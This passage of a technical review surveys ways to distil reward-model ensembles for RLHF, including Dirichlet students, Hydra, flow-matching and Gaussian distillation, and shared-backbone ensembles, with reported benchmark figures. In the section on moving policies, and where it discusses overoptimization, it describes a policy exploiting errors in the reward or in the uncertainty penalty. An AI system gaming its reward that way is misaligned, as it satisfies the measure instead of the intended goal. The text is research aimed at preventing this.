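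### When the average may be enough

The full ensemble's mean contains the same shared errors, so these failures are not a reason to keep it. If an ensemble helps mainly because averaging cancels its members' individual errors, a single model that reproduces the average gets most of that benefit. Some evidence supports this view. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics audit, no rule that used the spread chose detectably better answers than the plain mean. Ramé and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that simple averaging often did about as well as more complex ways of combining scores. Whether penalties on worst-case scores or variance do better in RLHF is a separate experimental question.

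It is also possible to use several reward models during training and keep none of them. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, distil the reward directly into the policy. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, solved for r, shows that every policy π implies a reward gap between two responses:

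implied gap = β · log[π(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x) / (π(y₂|x) · π₀(y₁|x))]

The distillation loss is the squared difference between this gap and the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) from an explicit reward model. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. The target is always finite, whereas DPO can push the implied gap toward infinity when each pair has only one label. In the worst case, DPO moves nearly all probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

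Given several plausible reward models, Fisch and colleagues score each policy by its improvement over π₀ under the model where that improvement is smallest, and look for the policy with the highest score. They show that the solution is the policy closest to π₀ among those that are optimal for some reward model in the set. This requires the set to include weighted averages of its members. For example, if two models assign exactly opposite rewards, the solution is π₀ itself, which is optimal for their average but not for either model alone.

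The loss they actually train on is

minᵢ [distillation loss for reward model i] + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

On each batch, the policy moves toward the reward model that it already matches best, while the second term keeps it close to π₀. The method never computes a variance. The members score a fixed dataset once, before the policy trains, so using an ensemble adds much less computation than in RLHF, where every member scores every new sample.

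In their main test, Fisch and colleagues simulated a known length bias by building training sets of 30,000 summary pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained five reward models on subsets with different length preferences. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels and the final scores, and it tended to favour longer summaries. When the training data favoured short summaries, the ensemble version generally did best, and its policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias to the training data. When the data strongly favoured long summaries, distilling a single reward model worked better.

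This success depended on knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the policy distilled from the ensemble beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 65.6% with one reward model and the 64.2% with DPO.

Training has already determined how the finished policy acts where the reward models disagreed, so the policy doesn't need an uncertainty estimate to act. But its output doesn't show how much the reward models would disagree on a new prompt. A developer who wants to detect drift or refer doubtful cases to a human after deployment has to keep the reward models or train another model to reproduce their spread.

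## Distilling the spread of an ensemble into one network

Distribution distillation trains a student to output the spread of the members' predictions along with their average. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) introduced it for classifiers. The student needs one forward pass per input, regardless of the ensemble's size, and can recover much of the ensemble's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But the student learns how much the members disagree only for inputs in its transfer set, and its estimates can be badly wrong on other inputs, which is a serious limitation for RLHF.

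### Fitting a distribution over predictions

In a task with K classes, each member outputs a vector of K probabilities. The student outputs the K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such vectors. The sum of the parameters, α₀, is called the concentration, and the average vector has entries α_k/α₀. For a given average, the larger α₀ is, the more closely the vectors cluster around it.

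The first step is to run every ensemble member on each input in the transfer set and store the M probability vectors. Malinin and colleagues used the original training inputs, but the method needs no labels, so it can use any inputs.

The student has the same K raw outputs z_k as an ordinary classifier, and its Dirichlet parameters are α_k = exp(z_k). Its average prediction is the softmax of the raw outputs, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to all of them. The student uses this constant, which has no effect in an ordinary classifier, to represent the concentration α₀, the sum of the α_k. For example, adding 2.3 to every z_k multiplies α₀ by about ten and leaves the average prediction unchanged.

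Training maximizes the likelihood of the stored vectors. For one input, the loss is

loss = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ ln Γ(α_k) − Σ (α_k − 1) · L_k, where L_k = (1/M) · Σ ln qₘ(k|x)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and L_k is the average logarithm of the probability that the members give to class k. The three kinds of uncertainty then follow from the student's outputs:

total = H(average vector)

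aleatoric = Σ (α_k/α₀) · [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Here ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of a vector drawn from the Dirichlet. The epistemic part is the same mutual information as before, with draws from the Dirichlet in place of the ensemble members.

Suppose two students predict which of two responses a rater will prefer. One outputs the Dirichlet parameters α = (1, 1) and the other outputs α = (10, 10), so both predict 50% on average. Under the first Dirichlet, every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Under the second, the probability most likely lies between 30% and 70%.

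| Parameters | Average prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| (10, 10) | 50% | 1 bit | 0.965 bits | 0.035 bits |

The loss is hard to minimize directly. On training inputs, most members give the correct class a probability close to 1, while an untrained student's Dirichlet is centred on equal probabilities and has almost no density near such extreme predictions. Malinin and colleagues address this with temperature annealing, applying a temperature to both the members and the student, as in ordinary distillation, but starting at 10 and later lowering it to 1. At a temperature of 10, a member that is 99.9% sure of one of two classes appears 67% sure, which is much easier for the student to match. In their tests, the method needed a starting temperature of at least 5, and temperatures above 10 brought no significant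 gain.

### Results on images

The main experiments distilled 100 VGG-16 image classifiers, each trained from different random weights, into one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a single network misclassified 30.4% of the test images and the ensemble 26.3%. A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction misclassified 28.0% and the Dirichlet student 27.9%, so learning the spread did not reduce accuracy there. On CIFAR-10, the Dirichlet student did slightly worse than the student trained on the average, with an error rate of 7.3% against 6.7%.

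To test the uncertainty estimates, the researchers mixed CIFAR-100 test images with pictures from LSUN, a set of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. They scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random LSUN image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-100 image, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Model | AUROC by total uncertainty | AUROC by epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
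| Single network | 75.6% | none available |
| Ensemble of 100 | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Student trained on the average | 73.8% | none available |
| The same, with extra inputs | 80.6% | none available |
| Dirichlet student | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| The same, with extra inputs | 83.6% | 86.5% |

The extra inputs were unlabelled CIFAR-10 images that the researchers added to the transfer set. These images helped both students, so only part of the difference between 73.8% and 86.5% comes from learning the spread. With the same inputs, the Dirichlet student's best figure is 5.9 points higher than that of the student trained on the average.

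The benefit was smaller on other datasets. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, a single network detected LSUN images with an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 92.2% for the Dirichlet student and 94.4% for the ensemble. Students distilled from 20 networks did better than those distilled from five, but larger ensembles gave no clear further gain, so the method doesn't need 100 members.

Epistemic uncertainty was less useful for finding the classifiers' mistakes. When Malinin and colleagues used the CIFAR-100 ensemble to find misclassified images, the area under the precision–recall curve was 67.2% with ordinary confidence and 57.6% with epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty may therefore be better for deciding which likely errors to send to a human, and a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction also provides it.

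### Outside the transfer set

The most important failure appeared in a toy experiment in which Malinin and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 3,000 points arranged in three spirals and distilled them into one student. Near the spirals, the student separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty correctly. But farther away, where the ensemble members disagreed strongly, its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low in some regions.

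An ensemble becomes uncertain far from its training data because its members extrapolate differently. The student's estimate of the spread is the output of one network, and the loss doesn't determine how that output extrapolates, so it may rise or fall.

The researchers repaired the toy student by sampling a thick ring of points far from the spirals and adding them, with the ensemble members' predictions, to the transfer set. The student's uncertainty then resembled the ensemble's, and its classification error barely changed (12.50% against 12.47%). Surrounding the data with extra points is easy in two dimensions, which is why this worked, but there is no comparable way to surround a set of texts.

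Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, prove a related bound for a different kind of student. If the true and learned distributions both change smoothly, the student's error on a new input is at most its error on the nearest transfer input plus a constant times the distance between the two inputs. They recommend a transfer set that resembles the inputs the student will receive in use, such as held-out validation data.

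Another disadvantage of reusing the training data is that the ensemble members have already learned to agree on it. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that the variance among the members of a CIFAR-10 ensemble was 0.0018 on training images, 0.0436 on held-out images and 0.1436 on images from another collection. A student that sees only the training images therefore has very little disagreement to learn from. The problem may be milder for reward models, which can't fit noisy preference labels as closely unless they memorize them.

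Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, likewise conclude that distribution distillation is useful only when the ensemble members make diverse predictions and are not overconfident. Their own method trains a single network instead of an ensemble. The network adds random noise before its last layer to produce several predictions, and a student branch learns the distribution of those predictions.

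### Following a policy that moves

In RLHF, the obvious transfer set is the preference data, perhaps with some responses from the starting policy. Training then moves the policy away from this data, so a fixed transfer set lacks the responses on which the ensemble members disagree most.

A policy would probably exploit the student's errors there, just as it can exploit errors in the reward. If the reward includes a penalty on the student's reported spread, a response scores higher than it should whenever that spread is too low. Optimization would then favour regions like those in the toy experiment, where the student underestimates the members' disagreement, provided that the average score is also high.

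One remedy is to refresh the transfer set during training. At regular intervals, the full ensemble would score a sample of the current policy's responses, and the student would train on the results. This needs no human labels, so the main requirement is computation. Suppose the ensemble has five members and the student is as large as one of them. Scoring a response takes five forward passes with the full ensemble and one with the student. Having the ensemble also score a random tenth of the responses adds an average of 0.5 passes per response. Training the student on that tenth adds about 0.3, because a training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. The total is about 1.8 passes per response instead of five, plus the computation for repeating some older examples to prevent forgetting.

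Refreshing a random sample of responses, with extra weight on the highest-scoring ones, is safer than refreshing those for which the student predicts high uncertainty. Selecting by high uncertainty is common when labels are expensive, but it would miss responses whose spread the student underestimates. The random sample, weighted this way, can also be used to check the student. If the student's spread falls further below the ensemble's from one refresh to the next, the policy is changing too fast for the student to stay accurate.

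Developers would still have to store the members and run them occasionally. None of the papers in this section tests the idea.

### When the spread has the wrong size

Even with a good transfer set, a Dirichlet student may not match the size of the ensemble's spread. Malinin and colleagues found that the student's uncertainties were close to the ensemble's on familiar CIFAR-10 images but consistently higher on unfamiliar images. Adding extra inputs to the transfer set didn't correct this.

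The likely cause is the loss together with the shape of the Dirichlet. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a student that gives very low density to any member's prediction, so the student widens its distribution to cover them all. Suppose four of five members give a response a 50% chance of being preferred and the fifth gives it 0.1%. The variance of these probabilities is 0.040. But the loss depends on average logarithms, which the fifth member strongly affects. The best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about 0.56 and 1.18, and its variance is 0.080, twice the true value. Its mean is 32% instead of 40%.

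The Dirichlet can also underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about (0.65, 0.65). Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.38 bits, while the ensemble's is 0.53, because the Dirichlet cannot represent two separate groups and puts some of its probability between them.

In the image experiments, the student overestimated the spread, but this did not harm detection. It overestimated most on unfamiliar images, which separated them further from familiar ones and preserved or improved the ranking. The student's probabilities were somewhat less well calibrated than the ensemble's. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 1.2% for the ensemble, 4.9% for the student and 9.3% for a single network.

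Such a student could therefore choose which cases to refer to a human, but its spread would need correction before use in a reward penalty. Rescaling would help if the student were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but if it exaggerated the spread more on less familiar responses, it would still penalize new responses more than the ensemble would.

### Students for large numbers of classes

The original loss fails with far fewer classes than the tens of thousands of tokens a language model chooses among. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) reports that training with this loss did not begin to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

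They traced the failure to the unlikely classes. Consider an untrained student with every α_k equal to 1, and an ensemble member that gives 99.99% to one class and divides the rest evenly among the other 999. The gradient of the loss is about 7.5 for the student's raw output on the likely class and about 8.6 for each unlikely class. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the figures are about 1 and 0.001. The Dirichlet student is therefore trained mostly to fit tiny probabilities that hardly affect any prediction.

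Their solution is to summarize the members first. For each input, they construct a proxy Dirichlet whose average is the ensemble's average q̄ and whose concentration is

β₀ = (K − 1) / (2 · D), where D is the average of KL(q̄ ‖ qₘ) over the members

More disagreement increases D, which lowers the concentration. Training then fits the student to this proxy by minimizing the KL divergence from the student's Dirichlet to the proxy, because the divergence in the other direction has the same problem with unlikely classes. Adding 1 to all the parameters of both distributions makes training more stable.

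The student distilled from an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks classified 77.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ensemble and 75.9% for a single network. When epistemic uncertainty was used to detect unusual images, the student's AUROC was within three points of the ensemble's on three of four test sets. On the hardest set, ImageNet-O, the ensemble reached 62.7% and the student only 53.2%, little better than guessing. The proxy Dirichlets computed directly from the ensemble members reached 62.9% on the same images, so the Dirichlet form was adequate for ranking them. The loss occurred because the student failed to predict the right Dirichlet for images unlike those it had trained on.

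Ryabinin and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. They distilled ten English-to-German models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could detect unsuitable inputs. The student's AUROC nearly matched the ensemble's on sentences with scrambled words (97.1% against 97.4%), but was much lower on inputs already in German (70.9% against 82.4%) or in French (60.1% against 73.6%). Total uncertainty was useless on French, where even the ensemble scored 25.0%, because the models were usually more certain about French than about English. The student's epistemic uncertainty was thus a weaker signal than the ensemble's, but still better than any signal available from the average prediction.

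### Keeping the members' individual predictions

A student can also avoid choosing a distribution by imitating each member separately. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) uses a network with one shared body and a small head for each member. The loss is the average of KL(qₘ ‖ pₘ), where qₘ is the prediction of member m and pₘ is the prediction of head m. The researchers first train one head to match the ensemble's average, then copy it M times and train each copy to match its own member. They train in two stages because starting with separate heads sometimes prevented convergence.

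This design can represent two groups of members with opposite opinions, which a Dirichlet cannot, but its measured advantage is less clear. For 50-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues compared each student's epistemic uncertainty with the ensemble's. The Dirichlet student was closer on ordinary, shifted and skewed CIFAR-10 images, and Hydra was closer on photographs of house numbers. Most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Larger heads seemed to improve Hydra, but they require more computation. Ryabinin and colleagues left Hydra out of their comparison because many heads with 1,000 outputs each require too much computation. That objection wouldn't apply to a reward model, which has only one output per head.

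Park, Nam and colleagues generate simulated members instead. Their method, EDFM, uses flow matching, a technique for turning random noise into samples from a learned distribution. During training, it takes the raw outputs z₁ of a randomly chosen member, a noise vector z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture

z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

A small network receives z_t, t and features of the input, and is trained to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. Starting from fresh noise and taking a few steps along the predicted directions simulates a new member's prediction. Repeating this gives as many simulated predictions as needed, with no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

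The slowest step, extracting features with a pretrained network, happens once per input. In the CIFAR-100 tests, this step took 1.4 milliseconds, while one pass of the small network took 0.05 milliseconds for a single sample and 0.21 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024. The method's calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 5.6%, compared with 8.4% for a proxy-Dirichlet student and 1.8% for the ensemble.

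EDFM also made better use of varied transfer sets. As Park, Nam and colleagues used inputs on which the members disagreed more, every student they tested made more diverse predictions. Only EDFM's likelihood on test images kept improving, while the proxy-Dirichlet student did best with moderate disagreement and then got worse. More disagreement in the transfer set therefore helps only if the student can represent it accurately.

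### Students for continuous scores

Reward models output a score and not a list of class probabilities, so a Dirichlet doesn't suit them directly. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, extend the method to other kinds of output by letting the student predict any suitable distribution over the members' outputs. For scores, the simplest choice is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². The loss for one response is, up to a constant,

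(1/M) · Σ (rₘ − μ)² / (2s²) + ½ · ln s²

It is lowest when μ is the members' average score and s² is their variance (dividing by M).

In the paper's toy experiment, ten networks learned a noisy curve from inputs between −3 and 3. The student then trained on the networks' outputs for a wider transfer set of unlabelled inputs between −5 and 5, which allowed it to reproduce their growing disagreement outside the original range. On five standard regression datasets, the student's average error was close to the ensemble's, but on four of them its uncertainty estimates were somewhat worse at identifying the largest errors.

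A separate variance for each response is still inadequate for reward models, because part of it may come from the constant that each member can add to all its scores for a prompt. Engineers could remove that constant before distillation. Alternatively, the student could learn how the members' errors on different responses are related, which is possible with the Gaussian distillation method of Park, Lee and colleagues. It represents a random member as

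f(x) = μ(x) + φ₁(x) · z₁ + … + φ_q(x) · z_q

The student network outputs the mean μ and the q factors φ. The numbers z₁ to z_q are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each set of draws stays the same for every input, so it defines a complete simulated member. The variance at x is the sum of the squared factors, and the variance of the score gap between two responses is the sum of the squared differences between their factors. A factor that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally has the same value for both responses, so it cancels.

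The researchers treat the real members as draws from this model and fit it by alternately estimating the values of z that best describe each member and updating the network given those estimates. Hydra is similar in structure but learns fixed weights for each member. Park, Lee and colleagues argue that this loses some of the variation, particularly when the student is much smaller than its teachers.

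Their regression tests support that argument only in part. They checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the true value:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Gaussian distillation | Hydra | Separately distilled small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 96.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Concrete | 95.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Energy | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Wine | 97.5% | 96.8% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
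| Power plant | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 96.1% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 96.5% |

Gaussian distillation was closer to the ensemble than Hydra on all six datasets. On the first two, its intervals were too narrow. Distilling each member into its own small network worked better on those two, but it requires one forward pass per member. The intervals also include the estimated noise in the data, so good coverage doesn't prove that the student reproduced the disagreement between ensemble members.

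On images, Gaussian distillation produced the most accurate student, at 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100. Its calibration was much worse than the ensemble's, with errors of 2.8% against 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% against 1.4% on CIFAR-100. The paper describes the method as consistently better than the alternatives, but the proxy-Dirichlet student had lower calibration errors on both sets (2.1% and 7.4%). That student was much less accurate, at only 67.6% on CIFAR-100. EDFM also did far worse here than in its own paper, with a calibration error of 11.4% on CIFAR-100, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

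### Language-model classifiers

In the same paper's experiments on language models, the teachers were four copies of RoBERTa (2019), each fine-tuned with its own LoRA adapter, and the student was the smaller DistilRoBERTa. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC).

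| Task | Accuracy: teachers | Accuracy: Gaussian student | Accuracy: Hydra | Calibration error: teachers | Calibration error: Gaussian student | Calibration error: Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.1% | 67.1% | 62.8% | 17.7% | 9.7% | 23.3% |
| MRPC | 87.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 4.8% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| WiC | 68.0% | 66.2% | 65.1% | 9.1% | 16.0% | 26.3% |

The Gaussian student did better than Hydra throughout but was two to eight points less accurate than the teachers. Its calibration was worse than theirs on two of the three tasks. Some of the accuracy loss comes from using a smaller language model, since separately distilled copies of DistilRoBERTa had similar accuracy.

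EDFM can leave the large model in place and add a small network to it. Park, Nam and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions, adding a network of 1.6 million parameters to LLaMA-2-7B, which has 6.7 billion. On the hardest of three question sets, EDFM's calibration error was 14.2%, compared with 9.1% for the ensemble and 21.8% for a student trained on the ensemble's average. They measured accuracy and calibration but did not check whether the simulated ensemble members disagreed on the same questions as the real ones.

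Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, did compare the two kinds of uncertainty. They trained Dirichlet students based on the language model Mistral-7B to classify texts. "Evidential" refers to treating α₀ as the amount of evidence behind a prediction. One teacher was a single model that received the same text with several different prompts, and the other sampled many versions of one LoRA adapter, so neither used separately trained models. The student ran 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble and had similar or better accuracy.

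For the test on unfamiliar texts, the models learned to classify Amazon product reviews and then received texts from other sources. These are the results for the prompt ensemble and its student, with uncertainties in nats:

| Unfamiliar texts | Model | Average epistemic | Average aleatoric | AUROC by epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Prompt ensemble | 0.02 | 0.03 | 47% |
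| Film reviews | Student | 0.02 | 0.11 | 82% |
| YouTube comments | Prompt ensemble | 0.08 | 0.17 | 89% |
| YouTube comments | Student | 0.03 | 0.57 | 90% |

The student detected the unfamiliar texts at least as well as its teacher, but not by copying the teacher's disagreement. On film reviews, the prompt ensemble's disagreement was not a useful signal, so the student's 82% must have another source, which Nemani and colleagues suggest is early stopping or the regularizing effect of the Dirichlet. On YouTube comments, the student's epistemic uncertainty was less than half the teacher's, and most of the extra uncertainty it showed was aleatoric. A system that penalized only epistemic uncertainty would penalize these comments far less with the student than with the ensemble.

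The student's design also limits how much disagreement it can represent. Its Dirichlet parameters are α_k = 1 + softplus(z_k), and softplus is always positive, so every α_k is greater than 1. With two classes, its epistemic uncertainty therefore stays below 0.28 bits, the value for a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1). If half of an ensemble's members give a class 90% probability and the other half give it 10%, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, which is more than this student can represent.

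### The experiment with reward models

None of these papers distils both the predictions and the spread of a reward-model ensemble into a student and then trains a policy against that student. Their tests use fixed sets of inputs, but training shifts a policy toward responses that score well, so a student could pass all of these tests and still fail when a policy is optimized against it.

To test whether students delay overoptimization as long as the full ensemble does, researchers could follow the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large gold model replaces human judgment. They would train one policy against the ensemble and others against its students, with the same penalty on disagreement. One student would learn from a fixed transfer set and another from regular samples of the policy's outputs. A student trained only on the ensemble's average score would show how much the spread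 contributes. The main comparison would be the gold reward each policy earns at a given KL divergence from the starting policy.

The researchers would also need to run the full ensemble on samples from each policy throughout training. The ratio of the student's variance to the ensemble's would show whether the penalty keeps its intended strength, and the rank correlation between the two variances would show whether the penalty still falls on the right responses. The researchers should measure both separately for the highest-scoring responses, which optimization has influenced most. If the ratio and correlation stay stable with a refreshed transfer set but decline with a fixed one, the fixed set is the problem. If they decline with both sets, the student probably lacks the capacity to represent the ensemble, or the policy is changing too quickly between refreshes.

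A useful comparison would be a student whose spread estimates are randomly shuffled between responses. Shuffling keeps the average penalty the same but removes its connection to individual responses. If the policy does equally well with the shuffled estimates, the benefit comes from a lower reward overall or from slower training, and copying the ensemble's disagreement more faithfully would not help.

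## Ensembles that share most of their weights

A distilled student has to learn the members' disagreement from examples, and its estimates can go wrong on inputs unlike those examples. An ensemble that shares weights avoids this problem because each member still computes its own score for any response. The members share a large pretrained network, called the backbone, and differ only in a small part added to it. But models with so much in common tend to make the same mistakes, so they disagree less than separately trained models would.

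### Four designs and their costs

The table lists the main designs from least to most resource-intensive. P is the number of parameters in the backbone, h the number in an output head and a the number in a LoRA adapter.

| Design | What members share | What can differ | Parameters for M members | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output heads on one backbone | The whole backbone | The heads | P + M·h | 1 |
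| LoRA adapters | The frozen backbone weights | The adapters and heads | P + M·(h + a) | M |
| Full fine-tunes of one pretrained model | The starting weights | All weights, but only after pretraining | M·(P + h) | M |
| Separately pretrained models | Usually the data and architecture | All weights from the first step | M·(P + h) | M |

The last two designs cost the same to store and run, but separate pretraining multiplies the largest training cost by M.

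A linear head scores a response as rₘ = wₘ · z, where z(x, y) is the backbone's final vector for the response and wₘ is the head's own set of weights. The average score is w̄ · z, where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. A single head with weights w̄ would give the same score, so averaging linear heads can't produce a score that a single head couldn't. The variance of the heads' scores, zᵀCz, where C is the covariance matrix of their weights, does add information, but it also depends on the response only through z. If the backbone represents a real citation and an invented one in the same way, every head gives them the same score.

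Small nonlinear heads can differ in more ways than linear heads, though they also receive only z. For such heads, *RewardUQ* describes a training loss with a term that keeps each head's weights near their random starting values. This term can be necessary because training can remove the differences between heads. For linear heads on a frozen backbone, for example, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the head's weights, so heads trained long enough on the same data converge wherever the data determine the answer.

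Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built a ten-head ensemble of reward models from Gemma-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. They trained one full reward model, froze its backbone and attached nine more linear heads. The ten heads have only 20,480 weights between them, so the ensemble takes up about 9.34 GB on disk, the same as a single reward model. Ten separate models would take roughly 90 GB. Training the full model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the heads took another 7. At that rate, ten full models would have taken about 510 hours.

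The paper calls the ten heads independently trained reward models, although they differ only in the last layer. On four test sets, the variance of the heads' scores for a single response averaged more than 4. The score gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied between heads, so constant offsets cannot be the only cause. But some of this variance may be left over from the random starting weights. With the reported learning rate and number of steps, the optimizer would typically move each weight by at most about 0.01, which is roughly the size of the starting weights that standard software gives a layer of this width. Leftover randomness can still be a useful warning when a response has features that are rare in the preference data, but its size depends partly on how the software initializes the heads.

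LoRA adapters mainly save memory. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 adapters on one image classifier with 16 fully fine-tuned copies. The adapter version had about 14 times fewer parameters and needed 9 times less memory. It was also more than five times faster at classifying images one at a time, but training took about as long, and every member still needs its own forward pass. The speed advantage would probably be smaller in RLHF, where the reward model already scores responses in large batches.

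### The first reward models of this kind

Coste and colleagues fully fine-tuned each of the five reward models in their ensembles. Ensembling still helped as the reward models grew, even at 1.3 billion parameters, almost the size of the policy. Since a larger reward model did not seem to make an ensemble unnecessary, ensembles that needed fewer computing resources became attractive.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three of the designs, each with three members and based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the linear-head version's backbone and all three heads together. LoRA adapters alone did not work well because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole backbone with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained separate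 adapters and heads on another.

In the best-of-n experiments, LoRA adapters and separate reward models gave the best responses, as judged by GPT-4. With PPO, the researchers couldn't fit three separate reward models in memory, and LoRA did better than linear heads. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, LoRA scored 4.35 and linear heads 4.20, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.1. The main results used the members' average score, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from that average worked about equally well. The experiments therefore show that adapters can improve a reward model, but they give little evidence of how well the members' disagreement measures uncertainty.

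Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the gold reward. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the gold reward fell with a single reward model, while the three heads did about as well as three separate models. The shared-encoder heads needed one epoch of reward training, compared with three for each separate model.

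This is encouraging, but the comparison covers one dataset and three random seeds. Taking the lowest score also lowers the reward on average, which could help even if the heads disagreed on the wrong responses.

### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement an ensemble loses when its members share training. They studied models that predict the next token of a text, for which loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the actual token. Even a perfect model has some loss, E, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible, and they divide it into two parts:

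average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first part is the spread, the amount by which combining the members lowers the loss. It reflects disagreement among the members and is zero when they all agree. The second part cannot be detected from disagreement and consists mainly of errors that all members share. The earlier result for reward scores has a similar split, in which disagreement and the variance of the averaged error add up to σ².

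Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine members by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one member gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and another gives the reverse. Whichever word comes next, one member has a loss of 0.105 nats and the other 2.303, an average of 1.204. The combined prediction is 50% for each word, with a loss of 0.693. The spread is the difference between these two losses, 0.511 nats, and computing it doesn't require knowing the next word. The mutual information for the same pair is 0.368 nats, but the two measures are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close.

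They measured this on web pages from August 2026, using several families of public models and their own small models that predict text byte by byte. Most of the ensembles were pairs or triples. The researchers multiplied the spread by S/(S − 1) for S members to estimate that of a very large ensemble. Within each family, it followed

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has 17–37% less spread. The invisible part fell faster, by 32–53% for the same increase in size, so the visible share of the reducible loss grew. It would still be a minority in very large models. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the central estimates range from 13% to 33% across the families. The highest figure comes from pairs of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, which also differ in their training data and methods.

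These shares depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. The central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The visible share rises with model size unless E is below about 0.20. Under the extreme assumption that E is zero, it would shrink with size in all four groups of public models tested. In a separate check that used a stronger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities, the visible share again rose overall. The spread doesn't depend on E, so its size law holds whatever the value of E.

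Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which seems to conflict with the growing visible share. But they compared wrong answers from different developers' models, while this study averages over every token of ordinary text, usually within one model family. It is unclear which pattern reward models would follow on responses optimized against them.

### The effect of splitting late

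Fine-tuning several reward models from one pretrained model resembles splitting a single training run near its end. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of the splitting point with byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters. They trained a parent model, copied it at the splitting point and trained the copy on the remaining data in a different order. They compared the parent and copy with two models that had different starting weights and data orders from the beginning.

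| How the pair was made | Training shared before the split | Spread compared with an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter copies | 0.5% | 90–104% |
| Full-parameter copies | 2.5% | 83–97% |
| Full-parameter copies | 12.5% | 66–72% |
| Full-parameter copies | 62.5% | 25–38% |
| Two LoRA adapters | 62.5% | 9–18% |

The ranges cover the model sizes tested. For the full-parameter copies, with b the amount of training before the split and T the total, the fitted law is

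share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

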